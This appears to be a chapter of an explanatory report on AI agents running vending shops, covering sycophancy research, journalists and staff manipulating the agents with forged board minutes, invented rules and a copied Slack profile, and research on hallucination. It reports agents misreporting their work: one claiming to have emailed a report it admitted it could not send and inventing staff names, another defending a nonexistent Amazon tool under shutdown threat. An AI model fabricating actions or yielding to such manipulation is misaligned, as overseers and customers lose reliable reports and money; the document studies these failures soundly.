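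*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) later gave a mathematical account. In its idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* sets how strongly training favours higher rewards, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model endorses a user's mistake half the time, and that training gives each endorsement twice the weight of a correction. Endorsements then rise from a half to two thirds. A model that started at 1% would rise only to about 2%, so the increase in percentage points is largest where the model was already undecided. When *β* is small, sycophancy on a question grows if endorsements earn a higher average reward than corrections.

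Shapira and colleagues checked how often publicly available reward models meet this condition. For each question containing a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the model's output became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on approval can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what the raters reward.

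OpenAI ran into the problem with ChatGPT a week after phase one ended. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and within days it was withdrawing the update because the model flattered users and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but users in a trial liked it, and OpenAI released it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings are most biased when the person who wrote the message also judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do.

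### Doubts about human feedback as the cause

Other recent research gives human feedback a smaller role. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models, using three tests. In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score before preference training that it had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

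These results suggest that assistant training may still be responsible, but at an earlier stage. Of the three tests, the closest to what happened in the shop is probably the one for social sycophancy, which includes validating people's feelings and accepting their framing when they ask for advice. Scores on that test rose by 27 to 35 points between the raw text predictor and the end of supervised fine-tuning. Much of the fine-tuning material also came from larger models that had been through preference training, so human approval could have had an indirect influence. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement on Claude Sonnet 3.7 without access to its intermediate versions.

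People's preference for agreement also looks weaker when researchers separate justified agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In the newest collection, which had contributors from five countries, the difference was only 1.5 percentage points. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

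In part of their study, putting a profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person wasn't the user, while long impersonal text lowered it slightly. Claudius's context window was full of chat with its customers. If the effect also occurs in shops, these chats may have made Claudius more compliant than it would have been if it had read only sales figures.

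### What newer models do under pressure

The evidence on whether newer models have overcome this problem is mixed. In *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a user who is sure of a false belief and argues for it over as many as 25 turns, adapting each argument to the last reply. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the user's belief on two sets of questions, one containing factual errors and the other stereotypes.

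| Model | Factual error, 5 turns | Factual error, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for factual errors include questions that the model never answered correctly, which made up between 2% and 8% of questions. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the conversations, including its own, so its result may be biased. Even so, every model gave way much more often in long arguments than in short ones, and Claudius dealt with persistent customers for five weeks. Emotional appeals were the most effective, weakening the model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them.

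In some models Tang and colleagues could also read the reasoning the model wrote before each reply. That reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of the turns they analysed in which a model gave in. In one conversation the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weighing them, and DeepSeek V4 Pro agreed at the twelfth turn. It had written in its reasoning that agreeing would be a lie and had planned to add a corrective note, but it left the note out of its reply.

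Haggling is different from arguing about facts, but *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes that agreeableness learned from human feedback may also explain why models concede too early in negotiations, separately from poor reasoning. Models resisted far more in a setting closer to a shop, which Wang (2026) tested in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*. Nine models estimated account balances on behalf of an auditor, and a follow-up message then disputed each estimate without new evidence. When the message came from the client's finance chief, who wanted a lower figure, the models lowered their estimates in only 2 of 371 trials, neither of which involved a GPT-6 or Claude model.

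The models gave way more often to people inside the audit firm. The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25% of trials when the auditor's boss called them too low, compared with 4% when a message just asked for confirmation. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in half of its trials and Claude Opus 5.5 in 2%. When the finance chief hinted at a job for the auditor, most of the models reported it to someone more senior. The agent in the Happy Hour case, by contrast, had welcomed Ben's $1,000 as an investment.

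Wang's models were much newer than Claudius, but they had an easier task. Auditing has explicit professional rules against accepting a client's figure without evidence, the evidence was in the file, and the client made a single request. Claudius had no published rule about discounts and faced repeated requests from people who enjoyed making them. Its customers also had a less clear role than an audit client, since they worked for the company that had set up the shop. The experiment is good evidence that recent models can resist an interested party when their role is clear, but it is less informative about how they would handle weeks of repeated, friendly requests.

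### Eagerness to help or poor judgment

Andon Labs thinks sycophancy explains only part of Happy Hour. It also found "a significant lack in general reason and intuition", and argued that no human would sell a Cybertruck for $1. In another case, a customer who pretended to have a $1 million budget asked an agent running a vending machine business to find new language-processing algorithms. The agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its research, but a human reviewer stopped it. The agent was trying to help, but it had also failed to notice that the job made no sense for a vending machine business.

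The sale of credits involved both kinds of failure. Mark asked only whether he could buy credit, and the agent came up with the fifty-to-one rate by itself. That looks like bad judgment, since a fair rate would have met his request. The later jump from $1,000 of credit to $50,000 looks much more like sycophancy, because it came after a customer, Ben, corrected the agent, and the agent began by telling him he was right. However, Ben was only holding the agent to terms it had already offered.

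Poor judgment could also explain the mistakes Claudius made without any pressure, such as passing up $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru. It is a weaker explanation for the return of the employee discount. By then a customer had explained the problem in one sentence and Claudius had announced the right remedy, so it only had to stick to its decision. The reasoning that Tang and colleagues recorded makes it plausible that a model can give in while still holding the correct answer, though they studied different models and did not test them running shops.

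The two explanations call for different remedies. If the agent can't tell a good deal from a bad one, it needs cost figures, better business training or a more capable model. If it can tell but gives in to whoever is asking, it needs something to hold it to its decisions. Anthropic proposed stronger prompts and regular, structured reflection on the business's performance. In phase two, discounts fell after Anthropic put a manager agent over Claudius. Agents have given discounts against explicit instructions, which suggests that a stronger prompt would not have been enough.

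Anthropic or Andon Labs could easily test whether Claude Sonnet 4 can recognize a bad discount. They could describe the $50 credit for $1 as another shop's promotion and ask the model whether it was a good idea. If the model said the promotion would bankrupt the shop, then it had the judgment it needed but failed to use it with a customer waiting. Neither company reports having tried this.

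## Accepting customers' false claims about rules and authority

Some customers got free goods by lying. For example, they told the agent that a company rule forbade it to charge, and it acted on the claim without checking. This is gullibility rather than sycophancy, because the agent's action would have been reasonable if the claim had been true. The employee discount, by contrast, was a bad idea even though the people who wanted it really were employees.

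Gullibility and sycophancy are hard to separate in practice, because a sycophantic agent can also use a customer's lie as an excuse to give in. Gullibility is the better explanation if the agent also accepts unchecked claims from people who gain nothing by them, and sycophancy is if the agent gives in after recognising the lie.

### Three weeks at the Wall Street Journal

After months of testing, Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of tricking Claudius, so in November 2025 the company offered the agent to the Wall Street Journal newsroom. Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine there, describes the trial in her Journal article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). The shop was a cabinet with a fridge attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so Stern stocked it and recorded what was inside.

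Claudius started with $1,000. The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model used in phase one, and needed Stern's approval for every purchase. At first only a handful of her colleagues could talk to it on Slack, and it was strict with them. It declined to sell cigarettes or underwear and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions".

Then the newspaper let nearly 70 journalists into the channel. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, it went along with her and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours the following Monday when everything would be free.

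Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, prolonged the free period. He told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. He had made the rule up, but Claudius set every price to zero. Even a real rule would not have justified the demand, since free goods would not help a person whose identity had been disclosed. Claudius could have noticed this without knowing the newspaper's policies.

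Around the same time, the agent agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", some bottles of Manischewitz wine and a live betta fish, and it gave them all away. Stern attributes these purchases to the first version, so she presumably approved them herself. The approval step offered little protection when the approver was also writing an article about what the agent would do.

### The boardroom coup

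After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to a second version, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 each without approval. Seymour ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special requests.

Long came back with forged documents. One, a PDF, presented the shop as a Delaware public-benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. The shop's supposed mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She also produced minutes of a board meeting that listed people from the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and temporarily halted all for-profit sales.

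At first, Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and called them a "fraud attempt to usurp your authority as CEO". Seymour replied that Long must get Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna to confirm the meeting on the record, and that it would keep its authority until someone proved otherwise. But after more discussion with Claudius, Seymour accepted the coup, and everything was free again.

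Both agents had treated the minutes as suspect, so simple gullibility doesn't explain well why they later went along with them. The agents may have come to believe the minutes, or they may have given in while still doubting them. Outsiders can't tell which, because The Wall Street Journal doesn't print the messages in which Seymour changed its position.

Seymour's check also had a flaw. Seymour sought confirmation from a board member, but seems to have taken the board members' names from Long's forgery. If so, Long had chosen the people who could confirm her claim. One of them, Rob, was probably the Rob Barry who had invented the compliance rule. Seymour should have asked Andon Labs, which had set up the business and could have said at once whether it had a board.

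Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius might have broken down because its context window filled up, making it more likely to lose track of its goals and rules. That could help explain why 140 messages about Moscow worked when shorter requests had failed. It is a less convincing explanation for the coup, since the agents still knew that Seymour was in charge and that the minutes looked forged. A full context window might have made them less likely to stick to that judgment, but the published messages don't show whether it did.

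Andon Labs shut the agent down after three weeks. The fish stayed in the newsroom.

### How much the newspaper trial lost

Stern's headline puts the loss at "hundreds of dollars", but in the article she writes that Claudius was "more than $1,000 in the red" after the first round of giveaways. The newspaper returned the PlayStation, which probably explains the difference. The console cost about $500 at the time, so the refund would have reduced a loss of a little over $1,000 to somewhere above $500.

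This works only if "in the red" means the shop was down by more than $1,000. The shop began with $1,000, so a balance more than $1,000 below zero would have meant a loss of more than $2,000, and one refund couldn't have reduced that to hundreds of dollars. Stern gives no final figure, and the second version gave away more stock after her count.

Later summaries mostly repeat the higher number. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* reports losses "exceeding its initial budget", and the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* reports more than $1,000. Neither mentions the refund. *Incident 1313* lists the cause as lack of capability or robustness, while the OECD entry lists it as social engineering, which means getting around a system's defences by deceiving whoever operates it. Software produced both classifications, so they add little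 to Stern's account.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) mentions the $80 limit alongside the PlayStation, which led one reader to joke that the agent must have combined seven gift cards. The limit didn't exist until the second version. It wouldn't have prevented the giveaways, because it restricted what Claudius could buy but set no minimum for its selling prices.

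### A manager elected by mistake

Anthropic's own staff had also lied to Claudius about authority. Before Seymour Cash took over as manager of the San Francisco shop, employees voted on a name for the new manager. One of them, Mihir, proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. Someone next suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive of the business, and, according to Anthropic, the people overseeing the project had to take control back from him.

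Only the first of these errors came from gullibility. Nobody is reported to have told Claudius that the staff were electing a person, so it apparently confused naming a manager with choosing one. This was the same kind of poor judgment that let another agent offer a Cybertruck for $1.

The Cognitive Revolution gives what may be another version of the story, in which one person rigged the vote by claiming to represent 164,000 Apple employees. The detail comes from an introduction that Claude Opus 4 wrote from the interview transcript and the host read out unedited, so it is less reliable than Anthropic's account. If it is accurate, the agent overlooked the obvious fact that Apple's employees had no reason to vote on the name of a manager for Anthropic's snack shop.

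Claudius could have prevented the false block vote by counting one vote per person. In phase two Anthropic gave it a tool for making and reading Google forms, which would have been enough for a simple ballot. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius had the tool before the vote.

Agents sometimes granted authority that they didn't have. Andon Labs describes one that set up its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. An agent that creates a board just by announcing it may also be easier to convince that someone else has created one.

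### MacBooks for $5

In another case, customers impersonated an Andon Labs employee. The company's software passed Slack messages to its agents with only the sender's name attached. Some users noticed this, made a Slack profile identical to the employee's, and convinced an agent to resell Apple MacBooks for $5 each.

The agent had agreed to the deal, but no laptop was ordered because a human still had to complete every purchase. Andon Labs classes the incident as a scaffolding failure and concedes that better foresight could easily have prevented it. The company plans to keep a human involved in high-stakes actions until it is certain that its models and controls can withstand such tricks.

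That plan conflicts with what the company expects in the long run. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that businesses will have little incentive to keep humans in the loop once agents work a thousand times faster than people. Andon Labs therefore wants to learn how to run organisations safely without humans in the loop, but in this case only a human stopped the sale.

The check worked because the fraud required someone to buy laptops. Barry's fraud required no such purchase because the goods were already in the fridge, and his colleagues could take them once Claudius had changed the prices.

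### Why an agent can't easily tell who is speaking

A language model reads everything in its context window as one sequence of text, including the owner's instructions, a customer's joke, a web page and a forged PDF. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message. But only training makes the model respect these markings, and enough persuasive text can outweigh that training.

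Ordinary software can keep the two apart more strictly. A programmer can write a database command in advance with a blank for the customer's name, and whatever the customer types is treated as a name, even if it looks like a command. No comparable guarantee exists for a language model. One reader on Slashdot compared the problem to old payphones, which signalled payment with tones sent down the same line as the caller's voice, so anyone who could imitate the tones could call for free.

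Prompt injection is security researchers' term for hiding instructions in material that a model is only supposed to read. Long's minutes came close to this, since they were a document whose contents amounted to orders. Keeping instructions perfectly separate from reading material would have helped only in part, because Barry's rule could still have reached Claudius as a claim about the newspaper. An agent that believed the claim might have stopped charging without being ordered to.

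A shopkeeper also can't ignore everything customers say about rules. In phase two, an Anthropic engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a US law from 1958, bans such contracts. Seymour cancelled the deal and apologised. A web search would have confirmed that the law exists, but Anthropic doesn't mention either agent looking it up.

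The employee who mentioned the law had nothing obvious to gain, so the agents seem to have accepted the claim quickly more because they readily believe what they are told than because they wanted to please. An agent also can't dismiss claims just because they sound unlikely, since the federal ban on onion futures is real but sounds more far-fetched than a newspaper's rule about identities in a chat.

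An internal newspaper rule, unlike a federal law, may not be on the web, so the agent needs someone to ask. In phase one, Anthropic let Claudius ask Andon Labs questions for free. The first version at the newspaper was meant to reproduce that set-up, so it probably had the same option. Stern doesn't report that Claudius used it before setting its prices to zero.

### What a human newcomer would have believed

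A person hired by Andon Labs to run the shop remotely could easily have fallen for the copied profile on their first day, with only Slack and a web browser. *Shutting Down SlackBITS After Impersonation-Based Malware Attack* describes how an attacker on a public Slack group posed as the writer Glenn Fleishman and got a security-conscious IT administrator to install password-stealing software. Like the MacBook customers, the attacker took advantage of Slack letting two people have the same display name.

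The newcomer would probably still have balked at the price. An instruction to sell laptops for $5 is a reason to doubt that the message comes from the boss, however convincing the profile looks, so the agent could have seen that something was wrong without verifying anyone's identity.

Barry's claim is harder to judge. He was a senior editor at the company where the machine stood, and a new employee might well have obeyed him for an afternoon. Most would then have asked their own employer how long the shop was supposed to give everything away. A new employee might also have taken Long's minutes seriously until they spoke to whoever hired them. It is much harder to imagine anyone accepting that they were a vending machine in Soviet Moscow, or that one colleague could cast a whole department's votes.

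Lack of information excuses some of the agent's mistakes, mainly those about identity, but not its failure to ask why a claim, even if true, should lead to free snacks or $5 laptops. A person would also have remembered being fooled the week before, and would probably have feared losing the job.

### What a checking procedure would change

A useful procedure would be for the agent to treat anything said in the customer channel as an unverified claim, and to change prices or authority only after getting confirmation from someone whose contact details it already had. It would then have emailed Andon Labs about Barry's rule, and Long couldn't have supplied the names of her own witnesses.

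But Seymour started with a procedure and then dropped it. Written instructions may not be enough if the agents can talk each other out of following them. Andon Labs could instead program the checkout to reject any price below cost until a member of its staff approved it. That would have blocked the free goods in both versions of the newspaper trial, whatever Claudius and Seymour believed. It wouldn't have stopped the announcement about Mihir, because an agent can post a false statement on Slack without changing a price.

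Such checks take staff time and cause delays that an agent may handle badly. Another agent had already responded to half an hour without a reply about refunds by imagining a nuclear crisis. An agent also needs to know what to do while it waits for approval. For the newspaper's shop, the safe choice was to keep charging the old prices.

### Whether the testers were too hostile

Several Slashdot readers defended the agent. One compared the journalists to adults taking sweets from a baby and thought the shop would have worked if people had played along. Another pointed out that Anthropic had invited the journalists to break it. Anthropic describes the newsroom as an adversarial environment that it didn't control, and it had added no new defences against manipulation. Logan Graham, who leads the company's team of testers, told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic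 offers users.

The more people try to trick the agent, the more likely it is that one of them will succeed. Suppose each person has a 5% chance (an invented figure) of finding a lie that works, and that their attempts are independent. With two liars in an office, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. With 70, it is 1 − 0.95^70, or about 97%. One success is enough, because a price of zero applies to everybody. The same agent could therefore seem fairly safe in a quiet office but be very likely to fail in the newsroom.

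Journalists were also a different kind of tester from the AI researchers who had tried to fool Claudius before. Graham called them the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen", meaning people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Long knew enough about corporate takeovers to forge a plausible one. The AI companies' employees were resourceful too, as the copied profile shows. Andon Labs values their attempts as free safety testing, but says it may move to friendlier settings if models notice how unusual their situation is.

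However, the testers' methods, forged documents and borrowed identities, are standard tools of business fraud. Real fraudsters would have more to gain than the testers did.

In 2026 about 25 journalists at *Fortune* tried similar tricks on Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One editor had Claude write a fake letter on hotel letterhead that named senior *Fortune* staff and presented a request as officially approved. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo rejected it. Vendo had also turned down requests for firearms and marijuana, and Petersson, commenting on the letter, discussed how hard it should be to get illegal goods from an AI. If the letter asked for such goods, Vendo could have rejected it for that reason without recognising the forgery. Claudius had also turned down cigarettes before it came to believe there was a rule against charging for snacks.

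## Invented payment details, staff and tools

Claudius took payments through Venmo, and for a time it told customers to send their money to an account it had made up. The falsehoods it believed at the newspaper, by contrast, came from other people. Anthropic covers the episode in one sentence and doesn't give the account's name or say how long the agent kept recommending it, how many customers followed the instruction or how much money the shop lost.

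The loss depends partly on whether anyone owned the account. If nobody did, payments would have failed and the first customer to try would have noticed. If a stranger owned it, customers could have paid the stranger, believing they had settled their bills, and only the shop's balance would have shown that the money was missing.

Outsiders also don't know whether Claudius was ever given the right account name. The published part of its instructions includes email and street addresses but no payment account. Claudius may have received the account details in a message that later dropped out of its context window, or they may have been in an unpublished part of the system prompt the whole time.

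### Why a model makes up a missing fact

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or piece of a word. After a question about where to send money, an account name is likely to come next. If the right name is in the context window, the model can copy it. If not, the model can still easily produce a convincing one, because it has learned what account names look like. It could also write "I don't know", so we still need to explain why it so often invents a name instead.

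Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. In the judging task, half the statements are true and half are random errors, and the model counts a statement as true if it gives that statement more than a certain probability. They prove that, roughly,

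rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × rate of statements misjudged.

The exact version subtracts two corrections. Both are small if the model's probabilities are well calibrated and wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong ones. Models judge spelling well and seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can only memorise birthdays, which follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. The name of an account for one office fridge would hardly appear in the training text, so Claudius could have got it only from its context.

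Later training should teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests AI companies compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

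They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 0.9.

OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on a set of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and the newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly, so o4-mini would rank first on accuracy. But o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong and gpt-5-thinking-mini only 26%, because the newer model declined to answer about half of them.

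Training on human ratings may make the problem worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so this training can reward a model for inventing an answer instead of admitting it doesn't know. If so, the training that made Claudius generous with discounts may also have made it more likely to make up an account name.

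Models can give wrong answers even when the information is in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues also asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claudius, was among those that got it wrong. But counting letters is unusually hard for models because they read text in chunks rather than single letters, and copying an account name from a message should be much easier.

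### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. It asks factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and a model loses points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + unanswered questions).

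So a rate of 50% means that when a model fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one half the time, not that half of all its answers are false. By this formula, OpenAI's two models above would score about 99% and 33% on their set of questions, despite being almost equally accurate.

The first four results in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

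| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its 11% rate is the share of the other 42% that it answered wrongly, which comes to just under 5% of all the questions.

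Models guess less than they did, but progress has been uneven. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the Artificial Analysis paper that introduced the test, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra then guessed more than GPT-6 Astra, even though only one model beat it on factual knowledge, so a model can evidently know a lot and still be bad at recognising what it doesn't know.

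These questions cover public facts that a model might have learned in training. A model can't be expected to know a shop's payment account from training, and an agent running a shop can look things up or ask. The rates are a reasonable guide to how readily a model guesses, but not to how often it would invent a payment account.

### False details in agents' work

In a closer parallel to the Venmo account, *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent, built on the open model Qwen3-32B, that answered questions by searching a factory's production data. Each search required the correct identifier, such as the code for a machine, but the agent could enter any text. In 72 uses of its tools, it made up 43% of the identifiers.

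When someone asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent searched for a made-up identifier, took the lack of records to mean there were no defects, and reported that quality there was excellent. Claudius may have been in a similar position, because it would get no error message after writing a wrong account name. It could learn of the mistake only if a customer complained or somebody checked the balance.

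Agents that fix software often make similar errors. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 4,398 attempts and found at least one hallucinated tool use in 43.9% of them. The figure was 32.3% even among successful attempts, so agents can often recover from such an error when their surroundings reveal it.

Agents also invent results when a tool doesn't work properly. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that they did so mostly when they had retried the failing tool at most once, and that those that retried more were mostly honest. Incomplete data was especially harmful because the agents didn't question it. Even the model that fabricated least, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 27.2% of its runs in which a tool only partly succeeded.

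Sometimes the software that runs the model is partly to blame. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked at 469 failed attempts in which commercial models had never used a tool. In 462 of them, the model had written a request to use a tool and a final answer in the same response. The software accepted the answer without running the tool, so the user got the result that the model had expected. An agent could wrongly tell a customer that it had placed an order for the same reason, without intending to mislead. Anthropic hasn't published enough about the software that ran Claudius to show whether this could have happened in the shop.

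### Telling an error from a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows is false and wants someone to believe. It is hard to say what a language model knows, but a practical substitute is to check whether its context window contained contrary information or whether it wrote in its reasoning that the statement was false.

Some inventions are easier to judge this way than others. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, distinguishes invented values, such as an account number, from invented actions and abilities. An agent normally has a list of its tools and a record of its recent actions, so if it claims to have sent an email when it has no way to send one, the correct information was probably available to it. An invented account name, however, may not contradict anything the agent can see.

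The best evidence that a model is lying is reasoning in which it acknowledges that it lacks what it claims to have. Andon Labs tells its reasoning models to write a summary of their thinking, because some would otherwise output only their actions. It also gives agents a place to write notes and reads them, despite telling the agents that nobody else can. But the company acknowledges that a more capable model could realise that people were monitoring its summary and hide its real motives.

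*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research that larger models are fairly good at estimating how likely their answers to simple questions are to be right. So even when a model's reasoning looks honest, the model may have some internal sign that it is guessing and not mention it, which would be closer to bluffing in an exam than to making an honest mistake.

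Most of the false statements that Andon Labs sees from agents seem unintentional, and the agents apologise and correct themselves when somebody points them out. But an apology is weak evidence that the error was unintentional, because a sycophantic model will admit to mistakes it didn't make, as Claude 1.3 did in experiments by Sharma and colleagues.

A false statement is also more likely to be an error if it benefits nobody. When later models lied to suppliers, by contrast, their businesses stood to gain. But a model trained on human approval may treat a satisfied customer as a benefit in itself, in which case almost any confident answer could serve a purpose.

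### The inspection report and the pricing team

Andon Labs' clearest case involves gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. Petersson asked an agent running on it for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. He asked again and suggested that it paste the text into its reply or email it to him.

The agent's reasoning was long and confused, but it recognised the main problem: "But we don't have the file." It considered saying so or asking where the document was. It also considered inventing a link, noted that it had to be honest and couldn't guarantee the link was real, and then decided that inventing one was fine. About the email, it wrote, "But we cannot send email. But we can say we did."

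It then told Petersson that it had pulled the report and emailed him a copy. It gave him a made-up link and a summary of an inspection on 31 July 2025, which had supposedly found no fire hazards and minor wear on the cabinet hinges, since repaired.

By any ordinary standard, the agent lied when it claimed to have retrieved the report and sent the email, because it had just written that it could do neither. It's less clear whether it believed a report existed. It had decided to "assume the report exists", so it may have thought it was summarising a real document that it couldn't open, though that hardly excuses inventing the findings.

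The agent's only motive in its reasoning is to satisfy Petersson. The agent noted that he was persistent and concluded that it should comply as well as it could. But a false assurance about electrical wiring could do harm if someone relied on it and skipped an inspection.

The same model invented a pricing team. Petersson said he worried that prices favoured the host company's staff, and asked who on the agent's team made sure they were fair, which assumed there was a team. The agent described four roles, including a compliance officer, and said at least two of them reviewed every price change. Andon Labs doesn't print the reasoning behind that answer, so the agent may have just gone along with the premise.

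Petersson then asked for names. The agent recognized in its reasoning that it had none and that it must "not fabricate real names". It then gave four generic names, including Alex Martinez as pricing lead, and said these colleagues worked together on all pricing decisions. It had also called them "placeholder names" in its reasoning, so it may have thought generic names were acceptable because they belonged to nobody. But Petersson had no way of knowing that they were placeholders.

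### The Amazon tool that GPT-5 defended

Another agent, running on the much more capable GPT-5, claimed to have a tool for shopping on Amazon. Backlund asked how it was using the site in "headless mode", meaning without a visible browser window. The agent replied that an internal script logged into Andon Labs' account, put the item in the cart and stopped at the last page so a person could approve the purchase.

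No such tool existed. When Backlund asked whether the agent was lying, it replied "No deception intended" and said that the script ran on a server, so it didn't appear in the list of tools on Slack. He asked for the tool's name and inputs. The agent called it "amz_cart_stager", listed five inputs and added that its checkout links expired after 15 minutes.

Backlund then threatened to replace the model or shut the system down, and asked the agent if it was completely sure it had the tool. The agent offered to stop preparing carts unless he re-enabled the feature. It never admitted there was nothing to re-enable, and in the same message it asked for someone to click the order button for a $299 Apple Watch.

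This is the worst of the cases by the test of correction. But Andon Labs published none of the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 knew the tool was imaginary. The published conversation also begins with Backlund's question, so it's unclear whether the agent had already made the claim or took the idea from him.

The agent may have sincerely believed in a script it couldn't see. Software does run around an agent without its knowledge, and Claudius, for example, had a partly false description of its own set-up. That might excuse a vague claim about a server, but the agent can have had no evidence for the five inputs or the 15-minute limit. Another possibility is that it was building on its own earlier answers about the script, each of which became part of the text from which it wrote the next. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own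 earlier ones.

Andon Labs describes the case as part of a pattern of agents inventing things to please customers. That fits the agent's first answer better than its later ones, because Backlund had made it obvious that he wanted an admission, and a purely sycophantic agent would have given him one. The threat of a shutdown gave the agent a reason to lie, but it had told most of its story before he made the threat.

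More capable models may still make things up in this way. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tested whether agents would refrain from using a tool when no suitable one was available, and many failed even in simple situations. It also found that training a model to reason better could make it hallucinate tools more.

### Whether the Venmo account was a lie

The invented payment account worked against Claudius's instructions to make a profit, because it directed the shop's income elsewhere. Customers gained nothing from it except a quick answer. Claudius also made up a colleague called Sarah and a meeting with Anthropic's security staff, though no customer had asked for either, so it could invent things even when there was nobody to please. The most likely explanation is hallucination, which is also the word Anthropic uses.

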